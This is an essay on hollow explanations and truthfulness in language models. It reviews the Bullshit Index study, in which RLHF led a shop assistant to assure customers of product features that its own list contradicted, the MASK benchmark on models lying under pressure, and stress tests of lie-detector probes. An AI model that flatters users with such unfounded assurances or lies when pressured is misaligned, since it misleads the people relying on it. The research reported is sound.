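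Feynman's best example of real science is an experiment on rats, which he attributes to a man named Young and dates to 1937. Young wanted rats to go to the third door from wherever he let them into a corridor, but they kept returning to the door where the food had been before. He painted the doors alike, changed the smells and covered the corridor so the rats could not see the room, and they still found the old door. They failed only when he set the corridor in sand, because they had been recognizing the sound of the floor. Each step was an intervention of the kind Woodward describes, and the last one showed what the rats' choice depended on. Feynman complained that later researchers ran rats through mazes without any of these precautions.

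Feynman was criticizing how people do research, and he did not propose a separate category of text. Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to doing so in *Fake Explanations*, a 2007 blog post that retells a joke about a physics class. Before the students come in, the instructor turns round a metal plate that stands beside a hot radiator, so they find the side near the radiator cool and the far side warm. When he asks them why, one suggests that it may be "because of the heat conduction and so".

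Yudkowsky's complaint is that the student would have said "heat conduction" if the near side had been the warm one. An explanation that fits every outcome equally well tells nobody which outcome to expect. One can put a number on this. If there are two possible outcomes and a person gives one of them the probability p, her uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is 1, its maximum. Words that moved her to p = 0.9 would reduce it to about 0.47. Words that fit both outcomes equally leave it at 1, so "because of heat conduction" is no better here than "because of magic", though it sounds more scientific. A physicist would have measured the plate at several points and concluded that someone had turned it a few minutes earlier.

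Some readers defended the student in the comments. One said that "heat conduction" has a known mechanism and equations, unlike "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Another thought the answer deserved a third of a point, and someone also commented that conduction is involved in the true explanation. Someone replied to the first objection that the phrase may bring real equations to mind for a person who knows them, but that this person would also see that the equations do not predict a warmer far side. For anyone else, the phrase is a password that earns marks. The same two words can therefore be useful shorthand between physicists and a hollow explanation to a beginner. In Cova's account of bullshit, too, a text's quality depends partly on who is reading it.

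Yudkowsky treats fake explanation as a distinct fault with its own name, but he locates the fault in the student, whose expectations about what will happen do not depend on the words he uses. We can apply the idea to a chatbot without first settling whether it expects anything, but only if we ask what its words lead a reader to expect.

### Putting the fault in the machine

Writers on language models have more often looked for the fault in how the models work. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a system trained only on form (the text itself) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". It defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what someone intends to communicate with it. The argument concerned systems that learn only to predict text. Chatbots now go through further training, so the argument is more a part of the subject's history than a description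 of current models.

The argument would not identify hollow explanations in any case, because it does not distinguish the scientist's answer from the sentence about internal structure when both have the same writer. Both would lack meaning in this sense for a program trained only on form that had written them, and both would have it if the scientist had written them. The argument does suggest that a system can learn the form of a text without its meaning, and an explanation has a very recognizable form.

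Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a related view by taking the word "model" literally and asking what a language model represents, in the way a city map represents a city. Ruyant answers that it represents a class of "appropriate" texts, which its makers have marked out. They filter the training texts, sometimes by how closely these resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and later train the model on human ratings. What a chatbot writes about bread is then an imaginary member of the class of appropriate answers. This might explain how hollow answers come about, since a hollow answer can fully belong to that class. A full explanation can belong to it too, however, and Ruyant does not try to distinguish the two.

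The most ambitious recent proposal is "epistemia", which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) define in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* as the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". They compare human judgement with a model's in seven stages and find a difference at each. The difference that matters most for explanations concerns causes. They argue that people reason with causal models and consider what would have happened under different conditions, while a language model relies on which words go together. As evidence, they cite studies in which models did much worse on causal relationships that were hypothetical or new to them.

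Like hollow explanation, epistemia does not depend on errors. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that it persists even when a model's answers are accurate. They worry about the reader, who had to compare documents herself when she used a search engine. A chatbot gives her one finished answer, so she can feel that she knows something without having judged anything. They distinguish this from trusting a machine too much, a description that implies the machine is the sort of thing that could deserve trust.

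They do regard epistemia as new and separate, but it is a condition of the machine and its user rather than a kind of text. A woman who reads the scientist's answer on a chatbot's screen and accepts it without checking has judged no more than if she had read the hollow one, so epistemia is present in both cases. But only the scientist's answer would let her go on to decide about the freezer and give her a way to check. The claim about causes is also too sweeping to settle which answers are hollow. The text about starch contains a causal explanation that a reader can use, whether or not the program has a causal model.

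*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, the Springer Nature post that warned of AI systems simulating expertise, takes a similar view. It calls their ungrounded citations, equations and formal language "synthetic epistemic fraud, even in the absence of intention", which comes close to arguing that such text is a kind of its own. But the post weakens its case by saying that these systems are better candidates for the name "bullshit machines", and by counting DeepSeek among them but not ChatGPT, although the two write in much the same way. It is also odd to call something fraud if there is no intention behind it.

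Yudkowsky defends a separate kind of explanation, the Springer Nature post defends something like a separate kind of AI output, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend a separate condition. Feynman, Woodward, Bender and Koller, and Ruyant each supply part of the case for this view. None of them proposes a kind of text recognizable by its missing components, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### Is it just slop?

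The public already has a word for poor machine-written text, which is "slop". The Oxford definition describes it as material produced with a language model that people often view as low-quality or inaccurate, and as unwanted or inferior. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, wanted something they could measure. They asked 19 people with expertise in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop, and sorted the replies into seven faults:

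- too little content for the length, and content irrelevant to the task;
- factual errors, and bias;
- repetitive or formulaic structure, poor coherence and an unsuitable tone.

Irrelevance came up most often, in nine of the 19 replies. Shaib and colleagues originally treated vagueness as a separate fault but merged it with low density, their name for too little content.

Low density is the fault nearest to hollowness, but a text can have either one without the other. Another constructed answer to the question about bread might read: "A refrigerator is usually at 3 to 5 °C. Wheat starch consists of amylose and amylopectin. Fresh wheat bread is about 45% water." Every sentence is accurate, specific and on the subject, and the tone is fine. But the answer doesn't link the cold to the staling, so as an explanation it is as hollow as the chatbot's sentence. A full explanation at three times the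 necessary length, with a cheerful introduction and a summary, would be slop, but it would still tell the reader how to store her bread.

Shaib and colleagues also had professional copy-editors mark faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries. The editors often disagreed about which texts were slop overall. Low density and irrelevance helped predict whether an editor would call a news article slop, but the best predictors for the answers were factual errors and poor structure. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the answers, at 55 words on average, may have been too short for the other faults to show. A hollow explanation is often only one sentence long, so a measure of slop may well miss it.

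A guide that Wikipedia's editors wrote for spotting machine-written text comes closer to describing hollow explanation. Dan Hicks (2025), in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, reproduces part of it for students. (He is not the Hicks of *ChatGPT is bullshit*.) Under "superficial analyses", the guide warns about sentences that end in a phrase beginning with a word like "highlighting" or "reflecting". In one example, a Pakistani sports federation receives an invitation to a pickleball summit in Asia, "highlighting Pakistan's entry into the global pickleball community". A reader expects the phrase to give a consequence or a reason, but it only restates the invitation in grander terms. The earlier sentence saying that the shopkeeper's sales "reflect" a complex interplay has the same problem.

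Asking a model to justify a detail can help expose a hollow explanation. The editor Eve Fairbanks, whom Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The LLM Style* quotes at length, tried this on ChatGPT after it mentioned market delusions "wearing a little tech-futurist hat". She asked why the hat was little. It replied that this was funnier, and that the delusion now looked like a raccoon with a conference badge. When she asked why a raccoon and not a frog, it said that frogs have "existential agency" and raccoons "logistical agency". Fairbanks concludes that such prose has no train of thought behind it. The blogger is less sure, and prefers to call the output bullshit in the technical sense, with each reply predicted from the one before.

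The exchange is not quite a fair test. A small hat probably is funnier than a large one, so the first reply was a passable explanation, and few human writers could justify choosing a raccoon if questioned closely. The program was also explaining its own choice of words. Sarkar (2024) argues that the "explanations" models give of their own output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced it. That is a different complaint from hollowness, since a chatbot could give a definite, checkable reason for its choice, with all five components, and the reason could still be false.

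### Objections to a separate kind

Hollow explanations overlap with bullshit as Cova defines it, but the two definitions disagree about some cases, and the disagreements matter. This is the best reply to the obvious objection that Cohen or Cova has already described hollow explanations and called them bullshit. Cohen's main definition does not fit, because the sentence about bread is clear. Cova's fits most cases, including the shopkeeper's answer, but it requires bullshit to seem interesting at first and to be easy to see through, and a hollow answer need not do either. For example, an answer about a rare disease might name a gene and a symptom and join them with "plays a key role in". If only a specialist could tell that nobody knows how the one leads to the other, the answer might not meet Cova's definition, but the link would still be missing. Cova's definition also covers some claims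 that are not hollow, such as the remark about the motor's vibration, which anyone could find out is false.

Wyatt's shorter definition gives a different result again, since the chatbot's sentence may not count as bullshit if it helps the reader even slightly, which it does by suggesting that something happens inside the bread.

These cases show that the category is more than a new name, though not that people need it very often. Calling the shopkeeper's sentence "trivial" would have done nearly as well. The advantage of asking about components is that it helps a reader see what to ask next, such as why the customers left in spring and not in autumn.

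Others will say that hollowness is a matter of degree, since every explanation stops somewhere, including a scientist's. Alpers and colleagues, for example, report that starch crystals start most readily near the bottom of the possible temperature range and grow fastest near the top, and that the combined rate is higher at refrigerator temperatures than at room temperature. This explains why the crystals form faster in the refrigerator, but one could then ask why the rates vary this way. At the other end of the scale, *The Value of Learning Names (2010)*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that it is worth teaching children that things fall because of gravity. That seems right, because a child who has learned the word can look it up and may come to suspect that a falling apple and a falling cup have something in common.

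This objection is largely correct, and Woodward's own account implies it, because a text can help its reader answer more or fewer what-if questions. The distinction is still useful despite borderline cases, since a text is clearly hollow when it doesn't help its reader answer any new what-if questions. But added detail doesn't always help. Someone who learns only that "starch crystallizes in the cold" knows more than the chatbot's reader, but is more likely to keep bread out of the freezer. It would have helped to learn that the effect reverses at freezer temperatures, where bread goes stale more slowly.

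People wrote such text long before language models existed. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, from 1673, a candidate in a mock medical examination explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to send people to sleep. Yudkowsky's student is another human example. Shaib and colleagues note that human writing can read as slop, and according to the Wikipedia guide, new human editors often insert their own commentary too. These examples count against the view, held by proponents of epistemia, that the fault is peculiar to machines, but not against a category that depends on the text. The long history even suggests that the category is a natural one.

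Language models have increased the supply of hollow explanations, and have perhaps made fluency a less reliable sign of knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that people tend to judge a speaker's credibility by how easily and confidently he speaks, which works tolerably well when fluent people usually know their subject. Yudkowsky's student stammered, and his "Eh, maybe" gave his classmates some warning. A chatbot writes as smoothly when it gives a hollow explanation about the structure of bread as when it gives a real one about starch.

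The remaining objection is that the same process also produces full explanations. A chatbot might give the scientist's answer on Monday and the hollow one on Tuesday, so it may seem arbitrary to put the two answers in different kinds. Defenders of a process-based account would say that both are bullshit, or that neither is. But people often sort texts by their content without knowing how anyone produced them. A marker can see that a proof is missing a step without studying its author, and the proof is incomplete even if the author's other proofs are sound.

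The objection does show that we can't infer from a hollow answer that a system cannot explain, or from a full answer that it understands. Some researchers have found what they call Potemkin understanding, in which a model correctly answers questions that would prove understanding in a person, then misapplies the same concept elsewhere. But whether a model understands what it explains well is a separate question from whether its explanation is hollow. In the bread example, the reader can settle what remains by using two sealed bags and waiting a few days.

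## Are language models indifferent to truth?

Hicks and colleagues inferred from ChatGPT's design that it is indifferent to truth, while Routledge argued that it isn't, because likely words are so often true ones. Other researchers have tried to measure indifference by estimating what a model represents as true and checking whether its statements to users depend on that estimate. Their results suggest that language models contain a good deal of information about what is true, and that how much their answers depend on this information varies with their training and the prompt.

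These researchers call their estimate the model's "belief". They usually mean the answer it gives, or the probability it assigns, when the prompt gives it no reason to answer differently. One can use the measurements without deciding whether this is belief in the human sense.

### The Bullshit Index

The most direct attempt is in *Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and five colleagues, who propose a "Bullshit Index". For each statement in a set they need two numbers. One is the model's belief p, the probability it gives to the statement being true. The other is its claim y, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that the statement is false. The index is

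BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim, M₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, M₀ is its average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two it finds likely and denies the others, M₁ is 0.85, M₀ is 0.15 and σ is about 0.354, so r is 0.7 ÷ 0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99.

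| Claims about the four statements | r | Bullshit Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | Lying |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Indifferent |

The index ignores the sign of r, which distinguishes a liar from an honest speaker. Ignoring the sign fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to keep track of the truth as carefully as an honest person does.

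The index is undefined for a model that always says yes, because there are no denials from which to calculate M₀. This is a problem, since a salesman who assures every customer that every product has every feature is a very good example of Frankfurt's bullshitter.

The index also depends on how readily a model asserts things, so it can rise without the model becoming indifferent to truth. A model whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and which asserts everything to which it gives a probability above 0.5, would have an index of about 0.13, even though its claims depend entirely on its beliefs. If the same model asserted everything to which it gave a probability above 0.1, its index would rise to about 0.48. It would have become reckless, but not indifferent, because it would still deny what it thought almost certainly false.

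### Training a shop assistant to please

Liang and colleagues used the index to study RLHF in an imaginary online shop. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks which of them have a certain feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner. The language model plays the shop's assistant and has a list of specifications that the customer can't see. In the three versions of each scenario, the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the question open. The researchers varied the cheapest product because customers would most like to hear that it has the feature, so an assistant could please them by saying it does.

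The researchers used a second language model to identify what the assistant had claimed about the feature in each reply. To measure belief, they asked the assistant separately whether the product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". The only other option was "no", so an assistant without the information could indicate that only by giving a probability near 50%.

They compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta:

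| What the assistant's list showed | Told the customer the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. Customer satisfaction also rose, and over 80% of replies received the top rating after training.

In one of the published conversations, a customer needs a microwave oven with a quick-start button. According to the list of ovens, two of the three had one, but the list did not specify whether the cheapest, at $377, did. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly named the two ovens with the button and said that the third was unclear, but it then recommended the more expensive of the two as the more affordable. After RLHF, it told the customer that all three ovens had the button and recommended the $377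 one.

After training, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues find that the models' beliefs about the facts stayed largely intact. The models changed how often they asserted things they gave a low probability, which is close to what Frankfurt described as bullshit.

Even so, the trained assistant was not wholly indifferent to truth. It claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the list showed it than when the list ruled it out, down from 76 points before training. Part of the rise in the index may reflect boldness, as in the imaginary example. The result is clearer under Stokke and Fallis's test, which is whether a speaker would say the same thing if she disbelieved it. The assistant gave its assurance in two thirds of the cases where its own list contradicted it, so most of its assurances would count as bullshit.

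The experiment shows how one kind of reward can affect small models. The reward depended on how pleased customers were immediately after the conversation, before they could discover that a vacuum cleaner lacked the right filter. Developers of commercial chatbots also use other rewards.

Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, two larger OpenAI models, which would make them almost completely indifferent to truth. These figures are hard to rely on. The correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87, so there is a mistake somewhere. The researchers also used only scenarios in which the prompt contained an unfavourable fact, such as an investment fund being risky, and checked whether the model disclosed it. The models presumably believed nearly all of these facts because the prompt had supplied them. If belief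 hardly varies, claims can't correlate with it much, whatever causes the claims.

### What the index cannot register

The index needs a definite claim that the model might also have denied, such as "The oven has a quick-start button." The shopkeeper's answer contained no such claim, so there is no y to compare with a p. If we scored its sentence about "a complex interplay" anyway, the model would surely give it a probability near 1 and assert it, which would count as sincerity. A model that filled its answers with such truisms and denied an occasional absurdity could have an index close to zero.

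Liang and colleagues treat empty text separately, as one of four forms of machine bullshit. They define "empty rhetoric" as fluent, superficially persuasive text that lacks substance, and give the example of a red car that "combines style, charm, and adventure". The other forms are:

- paltering, which misleads by means of true statements;
- weasel words, such as "many experts say";
- unverified claims, which the writer states confidently without evidence.

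The language model o3-mini labelled the replies. Empty rhetoric became more frequent after RLHF in all three sets of test questions, by 39.8% in the shop set and by 6% to 9% in the other two. It also increased by 20.9% when the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering, while the model's Bullshit Index did not change significantly. Empty rhetoric and indifference to truth may therefore vary independently, although the index was already near its maximum and had little room to rise.

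To find out which forms do harm, Liang and colleagues estimated how each one affected the quality of customers' decisions in the shop, with the other three held constant. They fitted the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁E + β₂W + β₃P + β₄U + error,

where Y is how well the customer's choice served them, and E, W, P and U record whether the reply contained empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering or unverified claims. A negative coefficient means that customers chose worse. After RLHF the coefficient for paltering was −0.89, compared with −0.49 before, and the one for unverified claims was −0.53. For empty rhetoric it was 0.11 before and 0.08 after, and Liang and colleagues count neither as a significant effect. If anything, customers who read empty rhetoric chose slightly better.

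Hollow explanations can be harmful. The customers in the shop needed to know whether a product had a feature, not why something had happened, and a flowery sentence about a vacuum cleaner contains no claim that it has a HEPA filter. But the owner who wanted to know why her customers left needed an explanation, and an empty answer didn't give her one.

People also disagreed about the labels. The researchers recruited 1,200 participants to judge 30 conversations, with ten people deciding whether a given conversation contained a given form of bullshit. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

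Participants disagreed partly because they saw only the conversation, not the facts in the assistant's instructions, so they could hardly tell whether the assistant had left out something important. But empty rhetoric should be visible in the text, and an alpha of 0.18 is discouraging for anyone who hopes to count hollow answers. Agreement may be low partly because "lacks substance" is a vague standard. Raters might agree more if they were asked whether an answer names a factor and links it to the outcome, but this would need testing.

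### Whether the information is there

A model's answers can depend on what is true only if the model contains information about what is true. Good calibration is one sign that it does. In a comparison that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its success rate well on multiple-choice questions, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

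Kalai and colleagues explain why one should expect pretraining to produce calibrated models. Take all the responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale so that everything again adds up to 1. Let L be the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, which pretraining tries to make small. The model's miscalibration at that threshold is then

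δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1.

If δ were large, a small change in s would improve the predictions, and training would normally have made that change already. The argument doesn't apply to later stages of training, which reward things other than prediction. It is also about how well the model matches its training text, so it is relevant to truth only where that text is mostly true.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. An overconfident model's confidence can still help separate better answers from worse ones. If a model gives 95% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time and 70% to answers that are right half the time, its confidence is too high in both cases but still higher for the answers that are more likely to be right.

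Researchers also look for the information in the model's internal state. While a model processes a sentence, its network produces many intermediate numbers. Researchers record these for many true and false sentences and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. Early studies found that this works for well-known facts, and some researchers hoped to turn probes into lie detectors.

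The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann were among those who raised conceptual problems with this plan. A probe learns whatever distinguishes the true sentences from the false ones in its training data. If the true sentences are also more likely, or more often follow instructions, the probe may have learned to recognize likelihood or instruction-following instead. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing probes for such faults in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) and regard their results as evidence for some of these concerns.

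Three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probes were scored on how well they ranked true answers above false ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is exactly backwards. On Llama, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

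However, the true answers had all followed the assistant's instructions and the false ones had followed instructions to play a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instructions were present. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same instructions to play a flat-earther. One probe reads the model's internal state as it answers the question "Did you lie?", and its score fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Another probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and two others hardly changed.

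A second test was even harder for the probes. The model received a sum, such as 7 + 6, with the instruction to write the answer in square brackets. The probe then compared the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". Seven of the eight probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The eighth scored 0.96 here but ranked answers exactly backwards in a test involving a character's private beliefs.

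Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that obeying meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the flat-earther and the other roles, even when both answers came after the same instructions. It also scored perfectly on the tests for obedience and two other confusions, which is less impressive because they had designed it to pass them. They expect that further confusions remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers came after the role's instructions.

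The new probe's success suggests that these models contain a signal that tracks truth fairly closely, even while they write falsehoods in a role. This is evidence against the view that models have no information about truth that could guide what they write. But they could still be indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, because a bullshitter may know the facts. A model told to be a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat regardless of what its internal state indicates. Showing that truth guides a model would require showing that changing the signal changes what the model asserts.

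### When guessing pays

Part of the gap between what models contain and what they write comes from how developers test them. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that even on WildBench, admitting ignorance can score below an answer with minor hallucinations.

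Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how sure it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, so it pays to answer only when more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want to add such penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucination would carry little weight beside them.

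The proposal would also help measure indifference. If a model answered fewer questions as the penalty rose, and skipped the ones it would have got wrong, its confidence would be guiding what it asserts. A model that answered every question whatever the penalty would look much more like Frankfurt's bullshitter.

A guesser isn't necessarily indifferent to truth, though. A student who picks the option she thinks most likely is trying to be right. If she is at fault, it is for not saying that she is guessing. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for the same man are a worse case, because the model seems to have had no best guess. Kalai and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong, and none gave the right year.

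These guesses are specific, unlike the answer the shopkeeper received. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". The birthday was in autumn, so the vague answer would have been true, but a test that requires exact dates would have given it no marks. The shopkeeper's question would never appear in such a test, and the people who rate answers to questions like hers may not penalise vagueness. So invented birthdays and hollow explanations probably have different causes, and better marking of factual tests might reduce only the first.

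Newer models are better than older ones at not guessing when a question has a false premise. Fisher, for example, asked about John Major's fall into a pond, which had not happened as far as she knew. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often Anthropic's models handled such questions honestly. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 56.7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 76.0% and Mythos Preview in 80.0%. The rates would probably not differ so much if the way language models produce text made them all equally indifferent to truth.

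### Lying as a separate finding

A wrong answer is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so a test for lying has to establish the belief first. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with about 1,500 cases. Each one concerns a fact that can be checked, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no questions, also ask two related questions. If the answers don't fit together, the model has no belief on the matter.
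2. Put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. It may have to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or serve a company that would prefer its customers not to know something.
3. Have another language model work out which claim each answer makes, and compare the claims. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. If the belief contradicts the facts, it counts as an error.

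Among the ten models for which Ren and colleagues list exact rates, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27%. GPT-4o lied in 45%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). A forum post about the research, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, makes only the weaker claim that honesty does not improve with scale, because other ways of measuring honesty gave weaker correlations.

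That claim may not hold for later models. Another forum post, *Smarter models lie less*, argues for the opposite trend, though it describes the correlation as not very strong. By September 2025 the best entries on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, including Claude Sonnet 4 with step-by-step reasoning, avoided lying in about 95% of cases. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Whichever trend is right, a test of accuracy alone would have missed the early models' lies, because their beliefs were becoming more accurate at the same time.

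These answers are lies only if they were also intended to mislead. Ren and colleagues built that intention into the situations and did not check for it separately. They offer some indirect support: after GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they released it from its role and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched their classification in 83.6% of cases. But the model may have detected the falsehood only when it reread the answer, as it could in someone else's text, so this result can't establish whether it intended to mislead when it wrote the answer.

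The test separates lying from error better than it separates lying from bullshit. A model that writes a misleading press statement because the prompt calls for one may be lying and bullshitting at once, like Stokke and Fallis's Fourth of July orator. To find out, one would have to change the model's belief, keep the pressure the same, and see whether it wrote the same statement. Liang and colleagues did something like this in the shop experiment when they changed the assistant's list. After RLHF, the assistant usually gave the same assurance.

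Another weakness of MASK is that its published honesty score does not penalise empty text. The score is the share of cases in which a model did not lie, including those in which it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A phrase such as "some people say" counts as making no clear claim, so a model could get a perfect score by answering every awkward question with a sentence like the one the shopkeeper received. *Smarter models lie less* criticises this scoring and favours ranking models by how often they state their beliefs.

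Scale AI puts evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. If Claude Sonnet 4 falls within that range, its responses matched its beliefs in only 60% to 70% of cases, despite its score of 95%. Some of the remaining responses were probably good, such as plain refusals to write disinformation. Others may have been vague and uninformative, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

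## Does a sound explanation show an ability behind it?

A teacher who hears a pupil explain clearly what a haiku is will usually assume that the pupil could recognize one. People tend to assume the same about a chatbot. If it explains well why bread goes stale in the refrigerator, it seems safe to ask it where to keep bread. Some researchers have tested this assumption by asking models to use what they had just explained, and others have looked at what happens inside a model while it answers.

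### Explaining a rhyme without rhyming

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o could explain this clearly and correctly. But when it had to write in the scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, and it seemed to recognize this when the researchers asked about the result.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, name this failure after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. They define it with some simple mathematics. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid uses, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs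 only a few questions to find out. A keystone is a smallest set S of questions for which

if a person's f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*.

A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if its interpretation of the concept, f, matches the correct one, f*, on every question in the test set S but differs from it elsewhere. An exam designed for people can mislead us about such a model. The exam would be a fair test if models misunderstood concepts only in the ways people do.

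Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify possible examples of the concept (such as pairs of words that might be near rhymes), generate examples that met given requirements, and edit examples (such as by filling the gap in a haiku).

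The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing, but they are not on the same scale. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that random guessing, which is wrong half the time, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. They did not double the rates for generating and editing, so about 40% of those answers were wrong.

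The researchers also tested whether the models had a mistaken but consistent idea of a concept or no consistent idea. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether that output was an example of the concept. Averaged over nine models, the two answers conflicted in 11% of cases. The paper doubles this rate and reports it as 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, did so in under 2%.

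In a further test, each model wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and marked its own answers. In one case, Claude asked about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly called them third cousins, and then did not accept that answer. About 31% of the time, models disagreed with their own marking or accepted answers they had deliberately made wrong. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, although it had contradicted itself less in the earlier test.

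### How much a definition proves

Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of right and wrong answers. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students often memorize a definition for an exam without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this by trying stricter keystones, which required a model to classify some examples correctly as well as give the definition. This improved the model's later answers only modestly.

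The post also complains that there is no human baseline, which is a more serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues did not set people the same tasks. They only print examples of mistakes that, in their view, somebody who understood the concept would not make. The post guesses that people would do better than the models, and still counts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly. (It understates the errors, however, by halving all three rates to undo the doubling, when only the rate for classifying needed it.)

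A baseline would matter because some of the tasks were hard or had debatable answers. To test the models on psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three qualified psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. When the vote split two to one, the study in effect counted one psychologist's answer as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of the bias cases but only 9% of the game theory examples, which have exact answers.

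Generating examples could be difficult for other reasons. One task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which all the numbers differed and a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate a game theory example. An economist could easily get such a table wrong at the first attempt, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't know what the term meant. Under the formal definition, however, a single wrong answer makes f different from f*, even if it was a slip.

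So the study doesn't establish that these models misunderstand concepts in ways no human could. It does show that a correct definition was poor evidence that a model would use the concept reliably, and this conclusion needs no comparison with people. One can see why by asking how likely the model was to get the definition right without being able to use the concept:

odds after = odds before × P(right definition | can use it) ÷ P(right definition | cannot use it).

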